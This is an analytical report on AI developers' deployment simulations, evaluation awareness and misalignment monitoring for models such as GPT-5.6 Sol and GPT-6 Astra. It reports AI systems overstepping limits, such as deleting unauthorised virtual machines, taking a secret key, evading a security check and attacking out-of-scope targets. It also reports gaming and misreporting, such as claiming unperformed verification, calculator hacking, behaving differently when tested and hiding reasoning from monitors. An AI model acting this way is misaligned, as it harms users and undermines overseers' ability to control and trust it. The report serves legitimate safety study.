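A model could recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so Williams and colleagues had monitors read each chain of thought and the model's actions, then rate how much the awareness had influenced its decisions. For stated awareness, rated from 0 to 4, the average was 1.14 in the scheming tests, 0.050 in the reward-hacking tests and less than 0.001 in both real and simulated traffic. For metagaming, rated from 0 to 100, the average was 50.5 in the scheming tests, 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests, 0.080 in real traffic and 0.050 in simulated traffic.

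These averages include transcripts with no sign of awareness, so they depend heavily on how often awareness occurs. If transcripts without metagaming scored zero, those with it averaged about 82 in the scheming tests and 67 in real traffic. On that assumption, metagaming is far rarer in real traffic, but the monitor rated it as influential there too.

The ratings are still a monitor's interpretation of what the model wrote. In the Astra card, OpenAI says that a similar measure doesn't establish causation. To do that, researchers would have to change the model's awareness and see whether its behaviour changed. OpenAI reports that its earlier work with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, found that o3's stated awareness had a causal effect on how often it misbehaved.

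The effect doesn't always make a model behave better. Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed o3 during part of its capability training, before any safety training. Stated awareness in alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. Metagaming also rose, even in a test where reasoning length stayed about the same. But misbehaviour stayed similarly high or increased in many of the alignment tests. One reason may be that a model can recognise a test but misjudge what it rewards. For instance, it might conclude that the test rewards obedience when the right response is to refuse a dangerous instruction.

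Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only because it knew they weren't real, the results are much weaker evidence of what it would do on a live network. AISI had not established whether this was why it attacked them. It also had reason for caution, because in earlier incidents models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

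### Why awareness probably doesn't explain the weaker forecasts

Williams and colleagues didn't include Challenging Prompts among the tests they checked for evaluation awareness, so the near-100% detection rates don't apply to the test that the simulation was compared with. In its plain-language summary, OpenAI says many of its own tests come from production traffic and don't have this problem, though it considers awareness a common concern for tests across the industry.

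The detector relies on format, which supports this view. A prompt that a real user wrote is unlikely to look like an exam question or ask for solution.py, even if OpenAI later chose it because an older model answered badly. Some of the prompts may still look like tests, since users also test models. There is no published figure for how often models recognise Challenging Prompts as a test.

Awareness of being tested would also have to affect some models more than others to distort a comparison between them. If it halved every model's failure rate, the test would still correctly show which model was worse. Saturation and the choice of prompts are a more direct explanation for several of the errors, including those on extremism and non-violent wrongdoing.

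### Recognising a test without saying so

Stated awareness and metagaming are both measured from what a model writes in its chain of thought, but a model could recognise a test without writing anything about it. In OpenAI's work on o3, one test pressures the model to falsify a log. Metagaming on this test fell from 54.9% late in capability training to 2.7% in the released model, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the intended reasons or had learned not to write down its reasoning about oversight.

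Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has looked for unstated awareness of being tested in a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of its findings about Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in 6.5% of turns, the internal activity suggested awareness but the output didn't mention it. The model stated awareness in only 1.1% of turns, so a search of the text would have missed most of the turns with clear signs. Researchers also have to interpret internal activity, and another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous.

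For Astra, this problem limits what outside testers could conclude. Apollo tested a near-final version for three days. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This large difference is hard to interpret as an improvement because Astra stated that it was in a test in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the high setting.

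Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". A low rate could come from a well-behaved model or from one that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. High rates, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's 36%, are more informative because they are hard to explain as a model behaving well for its evaluators.

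Apollo Research had reached a similar impasse before. In February 2026 it declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Scheming research*, a page listing its work. Ivanov reports in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* that the model's strong evaluation awareness was one of the reasons.

Transformer argues that Astra's true rate of awareness may be higher than Apollo's figures, because Astra writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models. OpenAI's tests make this plausible. Astra's chains of thought are shorter and more often empty than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and Astra has more control over what it writes in them. When OpenAI gave the models instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra complied in 60.9% of medium-length chains of thought and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning needed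 for a difficult task inside unrelated text. But recognising a test may require very little reasoning, since a file name can be enough to reveal one.

OpenAI checked whether stated awareness of being tested could explain Astra's better results in simulated coding work. It excluded every task in which Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol had shown such awareness in its chain of thought, and Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on tasks where Astra wrote that it was in a test. The check can't exclude tasks where Astra recognised the simulation without saying so, and OpenAI acknowledges that alignment audits need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

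## What does the simulation itself miss?

Deployment simulation avoids some problems of test suites because it uses ordinary conversations, but it can still badly underestimate a misbehaviour. Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, which turned out to be about 21 times as common as predicted.

### Mostly too low

Williams and colleagues published 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4. Twelve were too low, seven were too high, and one, for violent wrongdoing, matched the real rate. Five of the underestimates were off by more than 2×, while no overestimate was off by more than 1.5×. The rates in the table are per 100,000 replies.

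| Category | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5× |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× |
| Claims of real-world experience | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2× |

The forecast was below GPT-5.2's real rate for calculator hacking, emotional reliance and fabricated facts. A developer using it would have expected all three to improve, but they got worse. Calculator hacking had by far the largest error as a ratio, while fabricated facts had the largest absolute error, with 195 more cases per 100,000 replies than forecast.

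Underestimates matter more for safety than overestimates. If a forecast is too low, the developer may release the model without a safeguard it would otherwise have added, and users will encounter the problem first. An overestimate may lead the developer to delay a release or investigate a problem that turns out to be small. After several false alarms, a team may also stop taking the forecasts seriously.

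Adding a safety margin wouldn't solve this. Doubled forecasts would have been at least as high as GPT-5.2's real rates in 15 of the 20 categories, and quadrupled forecasts in 19, all except calculator hacking. But quadrupled forecasts would be too high in nearly every category, so they wouldn't help a developer decide what to fix.

### Separating the environment from the traffic

The 5.4 → 5.4 run, in which GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from its own deployment, let Williams and colleagues split the ratio of the forecast to the real rate into two factors:

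r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)]

Apart from chance, the first factor on the right is the error from the simulated environment, and the second is the error from the shift in what users ask.

The two errors can partly cancel. Suppose a misbehaviour occurs in 40 of every 100,000 real replies, but in simulation it occurs in 20 per 100,000 on GPT-5.4's own traffic and 30 on GPT-5.2's. The simulated environment halves the rate and the older traffic raises it by half, so the forecast of 30 is off by only 1.33×. If OpenAI fixed the environment and changed nothing else, the forecast would rise to 60 and be off by 1.5×.

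In the real data, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by about 2.5× instead of 21×. The researchers suspect the main cause was a sampling pipeline that differed from ChatGPT's production pipeline, and they say they have since fixed this. Calculator hacking may have been especially sensitive to such differences because it depends on the browser tool, though that is a guess. This is fairly good news for the method, because engineers can reduce these errors by making the environment more realistic, while they have no way to collect future conversations.

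The 5.4 → 5.4 run needs traffic from after the release, so OpenAI can't use it to correct the forecast for GPT-5.4. OpenAI can instead measure the environment's error on the previous model. The simulation estimated GPT-5.2's rate of harassment at 37.6 per 100,000, but the real rate was 56.0. Raising GPT-5.4's forecast of 36.5 in the same proportion gives 54.4, much closer to the real 63.4. The same adjustment makes the forecast for non-violent wrongdoing worse, moving it from 12.0 to 8.0 when the real rate was 11.4. Across the nine categories for which Williams and colleagues give the necessary figures, the adjustment reduces the median error from about 1.5× to about 1.25×.

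OpenAI published a check of this kind in the GPT-5.6 system card. It simulated GPT-5.5 on its own traffic and compared the results with the real rates. The median error was 1.2× for forbidden content and 1.5× for misaligned behaviour. These figures measure only the environment's contribution to the error, whereas the 1.5× median error that OpenAI reported for its earlier forecasts also included the effect of changing traffic.

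Some of the measured error is chance. If the simulated and real rates were truly equal, then with k₁ flagged replies in the simulation and k₂ in real traffic, about 90% of apparent errors would be smaller than

exp(1.645 × √(1/k₁ + 1/k₂))

Chance alone could produce an apparent error of about 1.2× with 200 flagged replies on each side, 1.7× with 20, and 5.2× with two. Most of the errors for forbidden content were consistent with chance, but several of those for misaligned behaviour were not, so the environment was probably still distorting those results. The check can reveal little about rare behaviours, because a real fivefold error in a category with only two cases on each side would look like noise.

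### Rates that change from week to week

Even a perfect environment would not solve the problem that misbehaviour rates change while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues compared how much each rate varied between weeks of a single deployment with how much it changed from one model to the next. The weekly variation was larger for the typical category, and the change between models was larger only for the categories that changed most.

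This analysis excludes GPT-5.4 because the data for that model covered too short a period. The comparison is also confounded because OpenAI sometimes updates the system prompt or makes other adjustments during a deployment, so a rate may change because of those adjustments rather than because users asked for different things.

If the variation comes from users, it affects both the forecast and the figure that OpenAI checks it against. The GPT-5.2 conversations came from about seven weeks, including Christmas, while the real rates for GPT-5.4 came from two weeks in March. Using only the latest conversations would probably bring the two closer together, as the researchers suggest, but a short window is more affected by seasonal patterns. For example, a forecast made from the last two weeks of December might contain unusually few questions about schoolwork.

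### Improving the pipeline restarts the checks

Each improvement to the pipeline makes past forecasts harder to verify, so OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5. As of July 2026, GPT-5.4 was the only model for which OpenAI had published a comparison between real rates and forecasts it had fixed before seeing those rates.

The improved pipeline may well be more accurate than the one that produced the 21× error, and the 1.2× and 1.5× medians are some evidence for this. But its forecasts for a new model still need a separate check, because those medians come from replaying an old model's traffic with that same model. OpenAI could redo the GPT-5.5 forecasts with the new pipeline, though it would be making them after the outcome was available.

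For coding agents used inside the company, OpenAI reported some agreement between simulation and real use. Its simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take serious (severity-3) misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored Sol's real internal use, it saw increases of similar size. This supports the method, but the prefixes came partly from an unfinished version of Sol, so the test was easier than forecasting the behavior of a model that nobody had used.

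### Failures too rare for the sample

Some failures would escape even an accurate simulation because they are so rare. Suppose a model does something catastrophic in one conversation out of every 10 million. The chance that at least one case appears in a simulation of a million conversations is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

If a type of misbehaviour occurs in one of every 10 million conversations, a developer would need to simulate about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and one case might not be enough for an audit to recognise a new type of misbehaviour. Yet a billion real conversations would contain about 100 cases.

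Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample risky prefixes more heavily and then correct for the bias. Suppose one prefix in 1,000 is risky, and the model fails on one in 10,000 of those and never on the rest. The overall failure rate is then one in 10 million. A uniform sample of a million prefixes would contain about 1,000 risky ones and, on average, 0.1 failures.

If the developer instead fills half the sample with risky prefixes, it will have 500,000 of them and can expect 50 failures. Risky prefixes now make up 50% of the sample instead of 0.1%, so they are overrepresented by a factor of 500, and each failure should count as 1/500. The 50 failures count as 0.1 in a million, or one in 10 million, which is the correct rate. The sample is the same size as before, but the estimate rests on about 50 failures instead of probably none.

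Oversampling works only if the developer knows which prefixes are risky, so it is less useful for finding blind spots. Suppose the model also fails on one in 10 million of the prefixes that the developer considered safe, and this roughly doubles the true overall rate. There is a 95% chance that the 500,000 safe prefixes in the sample will contain no failures, in which case the estimate will be about half the true rate. If one failure does turn up, it adds about two failures per million to the estimate, making it roughly 10 times too high.

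Researchers can apply the same idea to the replies. A model chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer a request safely thousands of times and then harmfully once. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but for 74% of them, at least one of 10,000 sampled replies was harmful. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%.

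To avoid drawing thousands of replies for every request, they made an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal activity that pushes it towards harmful answers. They drew replies from the unsafe version and gave each one a weight:

estimated risk = (1/k) × Σ [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

Here k is the number of replies, p(x) is the probability that the original model would write reply x, q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version would, and h(x) is 1 if a judge model finds the reply harmful and 0 if not. Suppose 50 of 500 replies are harmful, and the unsafe version was 1,000 times as likely as the original to write each of them. Each harmful reply then counts as 1/1,000, so the estimated risk is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies from the original model would usually contain no harmful ones. In the experiments, the method matched brute-force estimates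 with 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

Angell and colleagues also found that small changes in wording can greatly change the risk. They had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make a harmful answer more likely. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% in the worst rewording. A low risk for one wording is therefore weak evidence of a low risk when the next user asks for the same thing. A uniform sample of real prefixes at least includes different wordings roughly as often as people use them, though it will miss the rarest.

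Their estimates for a set of requests were more useful for prediction. From 30% of the reworded requests, they could reliably predict the highest risk among the other 70%. According to their paper, Jones and colleagues made similar forecasts in 2025 but estimated each request's risk from the probability of one fixed harmful answer, because drawing enough replies would have taken too much compute.

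A developer could in principle combine the two approaches, using real prefixes to represent what users ask and an unsafe version of the candidate model to bring out rare replies. Angell and colleagues say something similar would be valuable future work, since their own requests came from small datasets chosen because the models were fairly likely to misbehave on them. They tested only single questions to models that don't write a chain of thought, and their judge could make mistakes. Their method also requires researchers to know the kind of harm in advance, because they have to choose which way to push the model.

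### One reply, from one model

The published forecasts simulate only one reply per prefix, so they miss failures that build up over several replies. Suppose a new model is slightly warmer than the last one. Each reply may look acceptable, but after 30 of them a lonely user may write things that the old model's users rarely wrote, and the new model may then encourage the user to depend on it. The old prefixes contain the old model's cooler replies, so they would rarely lead to this situation.

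This may be part of why the forecast for emotional reliance was too low. In the split between environment and traffic, such an effect counts as traffic, because the 5.4 → 5.4 run uses conversations that GPT-5.4 itself helped to shape. But with a perfect environment, no forecast would have been off by more than about 2.5×, so traffic can't explain the whole 3.0× error for emotional reliance.

Simulating one conversation at a time also leaves out contact between agents, such as the coordination in the Hugging Face attack. An agent continuing a single past task has no other agents to contact, except any the tool simulator invents.

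### Uses that don't exist yet

Old prefixes can reveal some effects of a new ability. If a user once asked GPT-5.2 for help it couldn't give, the simulation will show how a stronger model responds to the same request. It can't show what people will ask for once they learn that the stronger model can do it.

The models in OpenAI's main study were closely related, and people used them in similar ways. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about larger jumps between models. World events, new products and new connections to other companies' software can change what users ask. Better sampling wouldn't help if none of the old prefixes brings out the new risk.

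In September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra system card about dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. ChatGPT conversations would be a poor guide to how such agents behave, because a person usually reads each ChatGPT reply before sending the next message. Internal use at OpenAI also seems to be changing. In simulated coding work, the company found more reasoning about grading and monitoring than in the same measurement for GPT-5.6, and it concluded that the conversations themselves had shifted.

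### Errors that the check after release shares

The check after release uses the same graders as the forecast, so it can repeat the graders' mistakes. It also applies the same filters to the traffic.

If the excluded conversations contained a fifth of all replies, and a misbehaviour were five times as common in them as in the rest, the true overall rate would be 1.8 times the rate in the filtered traffic (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8). The published errors would not include this difference, because the "real" rate excludes the same conversations.

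Grader errors can distort the measured rates of rare behaviours. Suppose a grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, which adds 10 false cases per 100,000. If the model misbehaves in five replies per 100,000 and the grader catches them all, the reported rate will be 15 per 100,000, and two-thirds of the flags will be false. If the next model misbehaves twice as often, the reported rate will rise from 15 to only 20, an increase of one third. The false flags also make forecasts look more accurate, because their rate stays about the same from one model to the next.

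Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had previously validated for its system cards, but OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.6 card that the labels may be less precise for rare behaviours. This could affect the five categories with reported rates below 10 per 100,000 in GPT-5.4's traffic. OpenAI also says that the grader for fabricated facts is known to be less precise, and gives this as one reason not to worry much about a predicted increase.

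### Reasoning that the model doesn't write down

The graders for misaligned conduct also rely on the candidate model's chain of thought. If a new model presents something it doubts as true but leaves the doubt out of its chain of thought, the grader for fabricated facts has much less evidence for flagging the reply. The measured rate of fabrication would then fall in both the simulation and real traffic without the model becoming more honest.

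Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of chats, to test what happens when graders can't see the chain of thought. The mean error for the misalignment categories rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The test doesn't show what would happen with a model that writes less of its reasoning in the chain of thought.

This had become a practical concern by September 2026. In its summary of GPT-6 Astra's safety, OpenAI said Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. In the full card, monitors that read only the chain of thought detected less about Astra than about Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra's shorter reasoning often left out or weakened the evidence. Monitors that saw everything also generally did worse on Astra, while those that saw only its actions and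 answers did better. In one coding test, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol was more open about bypassing the rule. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes avoid detection when told to.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an outside analysis, estimates that without writing out any reasoning, Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that would probably take a person 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra had nearly saturated the tests. OpenAI said it had no plans to let users turn off Astra's reasoning completely, but a model that can work without written reasoning may also leave more of its reasoning out when it does write.

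This complicates the finding that Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol in simulated coding work. OpenAI identified misalignment there by judging the chain of thought, so part of the decrease could come from reasoning that revealed less. The effect is probably smaller for the most destructive actions, which OpenAI's tests suggest a monitor could usually catch without seeing the reasoning. It could be larger for something like deliberately poor work, which is hard to tell from an honest mistake from the result alone.

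OpenAI said that if later models showed similar declines, it would probably soon be much less confident that its current monitoring systems could detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour. It was investigating monitors that read a model's internal activity instead of its written reasoning.

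## How do the findings change the model, its tests and the decision to release?

When a developer finds a new problem in a model, it can track the behaviour, write a test for it, retrain the model, add a safeguard, warn users or postpone the release. In June 2026, OpenAI wrote that deployment simulation had helped it find blind spots in its tests and had informed "mitigations and deployment decisions", but didn't say which ones. In its system cards from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports simulation results but doesn't attribute a delay or a change in training to them. Real use, often inside the company, prompted most of the changes that OpenAI has documented.

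| Response | Documented case | Source of the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Track a new category | Calculator hacking, on OpenAI's list since GPT-5.4 | Research published after GPT-5.1's release |
| Write a new test | Tests of whether a model stays within its task | Internal use; the Hugging Face attack |
| Change the training | Training to remember instructions during long tasks | Internal use |
| Add a safeguard | A monitor that follows a whole working session | Internal use |
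| Warn users | Advice to supervise GPT-5.6 Sol's coding work | Simulation and internal use |
| Delay | Suspended access to an internal model; a two-week pause in some training | Internal use; the Hugging Face attack |

Only the warning about GPT-5.6 Sol has a published link to a simulation, and internal use had shown the same problem.

### Tracking a behaviour, correcting a test, adding a safeguard

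Once OpenAI had a grader for calculator hacking, it could check every later model for the behaviour. OpenAI found no cases in its simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and no new kind of misbehaviour in an audit of the same replies. The absence of calculator hacking is only mildly reassuring, because the simulation of GPT-5.4 had underestimated it by a factor of 21, although OpenAI had improved the pipeline since then.

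A finding can also show that a test needs correcting. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 failed 13.2% of the Challenging Prompts on hate because the grader counted permissible translations as violations. In July, after OpenAI merged the hate and harassment tests, GPT-5.5 failed none of the prompts in the combined test, while GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 scored the same as they had on the earlier hate test. OpenAI didn't say how it dealt with the translations, so GPT-5.5's new score may reflect a correction to the test, a later version of the model, or both.

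Safeguards are often quicker to change than the model. One example is a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions for when a model should get the user's approval, such as before a purchase. OpenAI tested its effect in simulated workplaces with email, web browsing and sales software, using tasks designed to induce mistakes.

| Model | Bad outcomes without the policy | Bad outcomes with the policy |
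|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy prevented more than half of Sol's bad outcomes, including most of its unauthorised transactions. It made much less difference to Astra, which already behaved better without the policy than Sol did with it. The instructions were therefore only a partial substitute for a better model.

*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) gives a clearer example, from outside the AI laboratories, of simulation changing a system before customers used it. It describes how Nubank, a digital bank, screens its customer-service agents. The bank could run 100 simulated tasks in under ten minutes, and its evaluators found cases where a new version behaved worse than the old one. The screen also caught failed tool calls and a configuration that lacked the software for recognising tool calls in the model's output. Most of these were ordinary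 engineering faults. Nubank's teams used such findings to refine candidate agents, but the bank still relied on live results to decide what to deploy. The simulation used imitations of any tools that could make changes, so it couldn't show how the real systems behind those tools would respond.

### GPT-5.5: a small increase in overstepping

In the simulation of internal coding work, GPT-5.5 overstepped slightly more often than GPT-5.4, mostly in minor ways such as acting when the user had only asked a question. OpenAI treated the result as further evidence that GPT-5.5 was unlikely to do anything severely misaligned inside the company. It released the model without describing any change made in response, even though this was the most specific finding the simulation had yet produced. That decision was reasonable because the increase was small and the faults were mostly minor.

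Overstepping then became more common in GPT-5.6 Sol, the next flagship model, so a specific diagnosis didn't guarantee a fix. OpenAI may have tried to reduce the behaviour and failed, or other changes in training may have outweighed its efforts.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: a forecast that came with a warning

The simulation correctly forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take serious (severity-3) misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5 when OpenAI's employees used it for coding. In one case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it deleted work on three others without asking. In another, it wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation when it hadn't. OpenAI suspected that the increase came partly from Sol's persistence at the highest reasoning settings, which employees used widely. Instructions that urged the model to keep going could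 make the problem worse.

OpenAI released Sol anyway, reasoning that the absolute rates were low. It described the model's tendency to exceed the user's intent in the first of the card's six main points and advised people to supervise the model's coding work, particularly on long tasks. It also made reducing this behaviour a major focus of its research on future models.

This is the closest thing to a documented case of a simulation affecting a release, but the simulation's influence can't be separated from that of the internal monitoring. The warning also leaves users to do much of the work of catching the agent's mistakes. People usually give an agent a task lasting several hours so that they don't have to watch every step, and they may notice a mistaken deletion only after it has happened.

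For ordinary ChatGPT use, the simulation predicted that Sol would produce about as much forbidden content overall as GPT-5.5, but 40% more sexual content. The predicted rate of sexual content rose from about 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, or 200,000 more cases per billion replies. OpenAI judged that the rate was still low and that the increase didn't materially change the model's overall risk.

There were good reasons to doubt the forecast. In Williams and colleagues' data, sexual content was the only category of forbidden content where the simulation had predicted the wrong direction of change in all three earlier model changes. Sol also did no worse than GPT-5.5 on the Challenging Prompts for sexual content, failing 5.2% of them compared with 5.6% for GPT-5.5.

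OpenAI had also used a lenient statistical test. The company counted a change as significant if chance would produce a difference that large less than 10% of the time, and didn't correct for testing many categories. With about 20 categories, chance alone could produce up to two significant changes, one of them an increase. OpenAI reported four significant changes, an increase in sexual content and decreases in harmful mental-health replies, concealed uncertainty and misrepresented work.

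The simulation and the test also gave different results for gore, the new name for the graphic-violence category. Sol failed 29.2% of the test's gore prompts, up from 20.0% for GPT-5.5, but the simulation showed no significant change. The smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, failed 40.0% and 41.5%. A forecast of real use would have been most informative for these two models, but OpenAI simulated only Sol. OpenAI pointed to ChatGPT's additional protections for users believed to be under 18, which address only part of the risk.

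Comparing the harassment forecasts in OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.5 and Sol could mislead readers, because most of the apparent improvement came from changes in the measurement. In April, OpenAI estimated that about 56 in every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.5 would break its harassment policy. In July, it estimated 8.6 per 100,000 for Sol. When it simulated both models with the new pipeline, it found no significant change in harassment.

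### GPT-6 Astra: half as many serious flags

In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or higher and Sol received 73. If each of the 107 flags were equally likely to go to either model, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 4,000 times.

Less serious flags also fell, from 19.46% to 13.62% of tasks. Deception, concealed uncertainty and reward hacking became less common, but searching for credentials became more common. In one simulated run, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Without asking permission, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages.

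The comparison supports OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol, at least for internal coding work, although Astra's shorter written reasoning and more frequent awareness of being tested leave some doubt. It doesn't establish that Astra is better than every earlier model. In April, OpenAI reported a severity-3 rate of 0.01% for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, about a sixth of Astra's 0.063%. OpenAI has since changed the severity scale, expanded the list of categories and used different tasks, so these figures aren't directly comparable. OpenAI would need to run GPT-5.5 on the same tasks with the same monitor to find out whether Astra has undone the increase that came with Sol.

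Although the forecast was favourable, OpenAI released Astra with monitoring for misalignment extended to all outside use in which the model has tools. OpenAI said this takes significant computing power. If the monitor detects possible unauthorised activity, ChatGPT or Codex may pause and ask the user to review the action. In the API, the task stops. OpenAI warns in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that these checks can interrupt legitimate work.

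OpenAI based this system on its internal monitor, which alerts people who can stop a task. It said that using Astra inside the company had shaped the safeguards. OpenAI also introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before employees can use it, followed by a period of restricted access. It paused work on Astra models that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

### What result would stop a release?

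None of these three system cards gives a simulated rate that would have stopped the release. OpenAI says it is cautious about using the forecasts this way because, if a pipeline sometimes makes very large errors, a forecast of a sharp increase may reflect a fault in the pipeline instead of a change in the model.

That caution makes it easy to discount bad news. OpenAI questioned the measurement when fabricated facts appeared to increase, first for GPT-5.5 and then for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its doubts were plausible both times, and it did accept the forecast that Sol would overstep more severely. But without a limit set in advance, outsiders can't tell whether the same measurement problems would have led it to doubt an improvement.

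OpenAI has set such a limit elsewhere. Before comparing GPT-5.5's knowledge of biochemistry with GPT-5.4's, OpenAI decided that a 30% jump in the score would require further investigation. The score rose by 1.35 percentage points. A similar rule for simulations could, for example, require people to read a sample of serious flags if the number doubles, and to delay the release until they have decided whether the increase is real. This would allow for errors in the pipeline and still settle the response before the result is known.

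### The long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the fullest published example of a finding changing a model. OpenAI designed the model, which was internal, to work on its own for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

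OpenAI first gave a limited internal group access to the model and monitored how it behaved. Earlier models tended to stop and return to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. It once published results outside the company even though its user had told it to post them only internally. In another case, it got around a security check through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI's existing tests, which it had written for models that worked for shorter periods, hadn't captured this behaviour.

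A deployment simulation might have missed some of it too. If a model escapes a restriction through a flaw that nobody knows about, a tool simulator can't reliably reproduce that flaw. It might return a refusal where the real system would have let the model through.

OpenAI suspended access to the model and made several changes:

- It turned the observed failures into adversarial tests that better matched the length and variety of real tasks.
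- It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as a task went on, and trained this model to remember them better. OpenAI says the model then stayed aligned for longer.
- It built a monitor that considers the whole course of a session instead of judging each action separately. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.
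- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done and when the monitor had intervened.

OpenAI then reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had not seen any serious attempt to get around the safeguards succeed.

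This replay resembles deployment simulation, but OpenAI chose the tasks because the model had already misbehaved on them. The replay could therefore show whether the safeguards would catch a familiar problem, but not how often the model would cause a new one. The model didn't always repeat the same action, partly because OpenAI couldn't reconstruct the original situations perfectly.

The account gives no figures for the number of situations, the share of actions caught or the false alarms. Its severity ratings are also questionable, because they may be right about the harm done but understate what the model would try. In one miss rated low-severity, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it ran. In another, the model tried and failed to enter computing environments that belonged to other employees.

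Even so, limited use is valuable when a model can do something new. In this case, OpenAI found the failures while few people had access, and it could withdraw the model quickly. It also reported that progress on the tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in later use.

### A test built after the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face led to another delay, a two-week pause in some of OpenAI's most advanced training, including some for Astra. OpenAI used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training. Ideally, a forecast would have prompted this work before the attack.

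OpenAI also built a test of whether a model stays within the scope of its task. It started with ExploitGym, an academic set of cybersecurity problems in which a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. The Hugging Face incident had centered on difficult problems from this set. OpenAI selected some of the hardest problems and placed a second flag in the surrounding test system, which the model had no permission to attack. Reaching that flag took substantial effort but was easier than solving the assigned problem. A model that stays within scope should leave the second flag alone, however many times its legitimate attempts fail.

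The launch announcement says that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. The system card gives Sol's rate as 55.4% at the highest reasoning setting. OpenAI ran both models without the safeguards that protect public use. Astra solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of attempts, so it usually failed the task without going beyond the authorised target.

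OpenAI also checked whether the models thought about contacting other agents during these problems, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack had done. Sol speculated about this in 43% of sampled runs. Astra did so in under 4%, and arguably tried to make contact in 0.2%.

These are large improvements, but a score of zero doesn't rule out failures in other situations, since the test used only two planted services and one kind of task.

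Astra attacked outside targets in the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity test, which is a direct reason for caution. In a subset of runs chosen because such behaviour was more likely, Astra considered the limits of its task every time but often broke them anyway. It often asked for permission, yet sometimes continued after receiving only automated messages. Even if Astra suspected a simulation, the two tests show that a model can score perfectly on one test of a behaviour and fail another.

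### Improving the score without improving the behaviour

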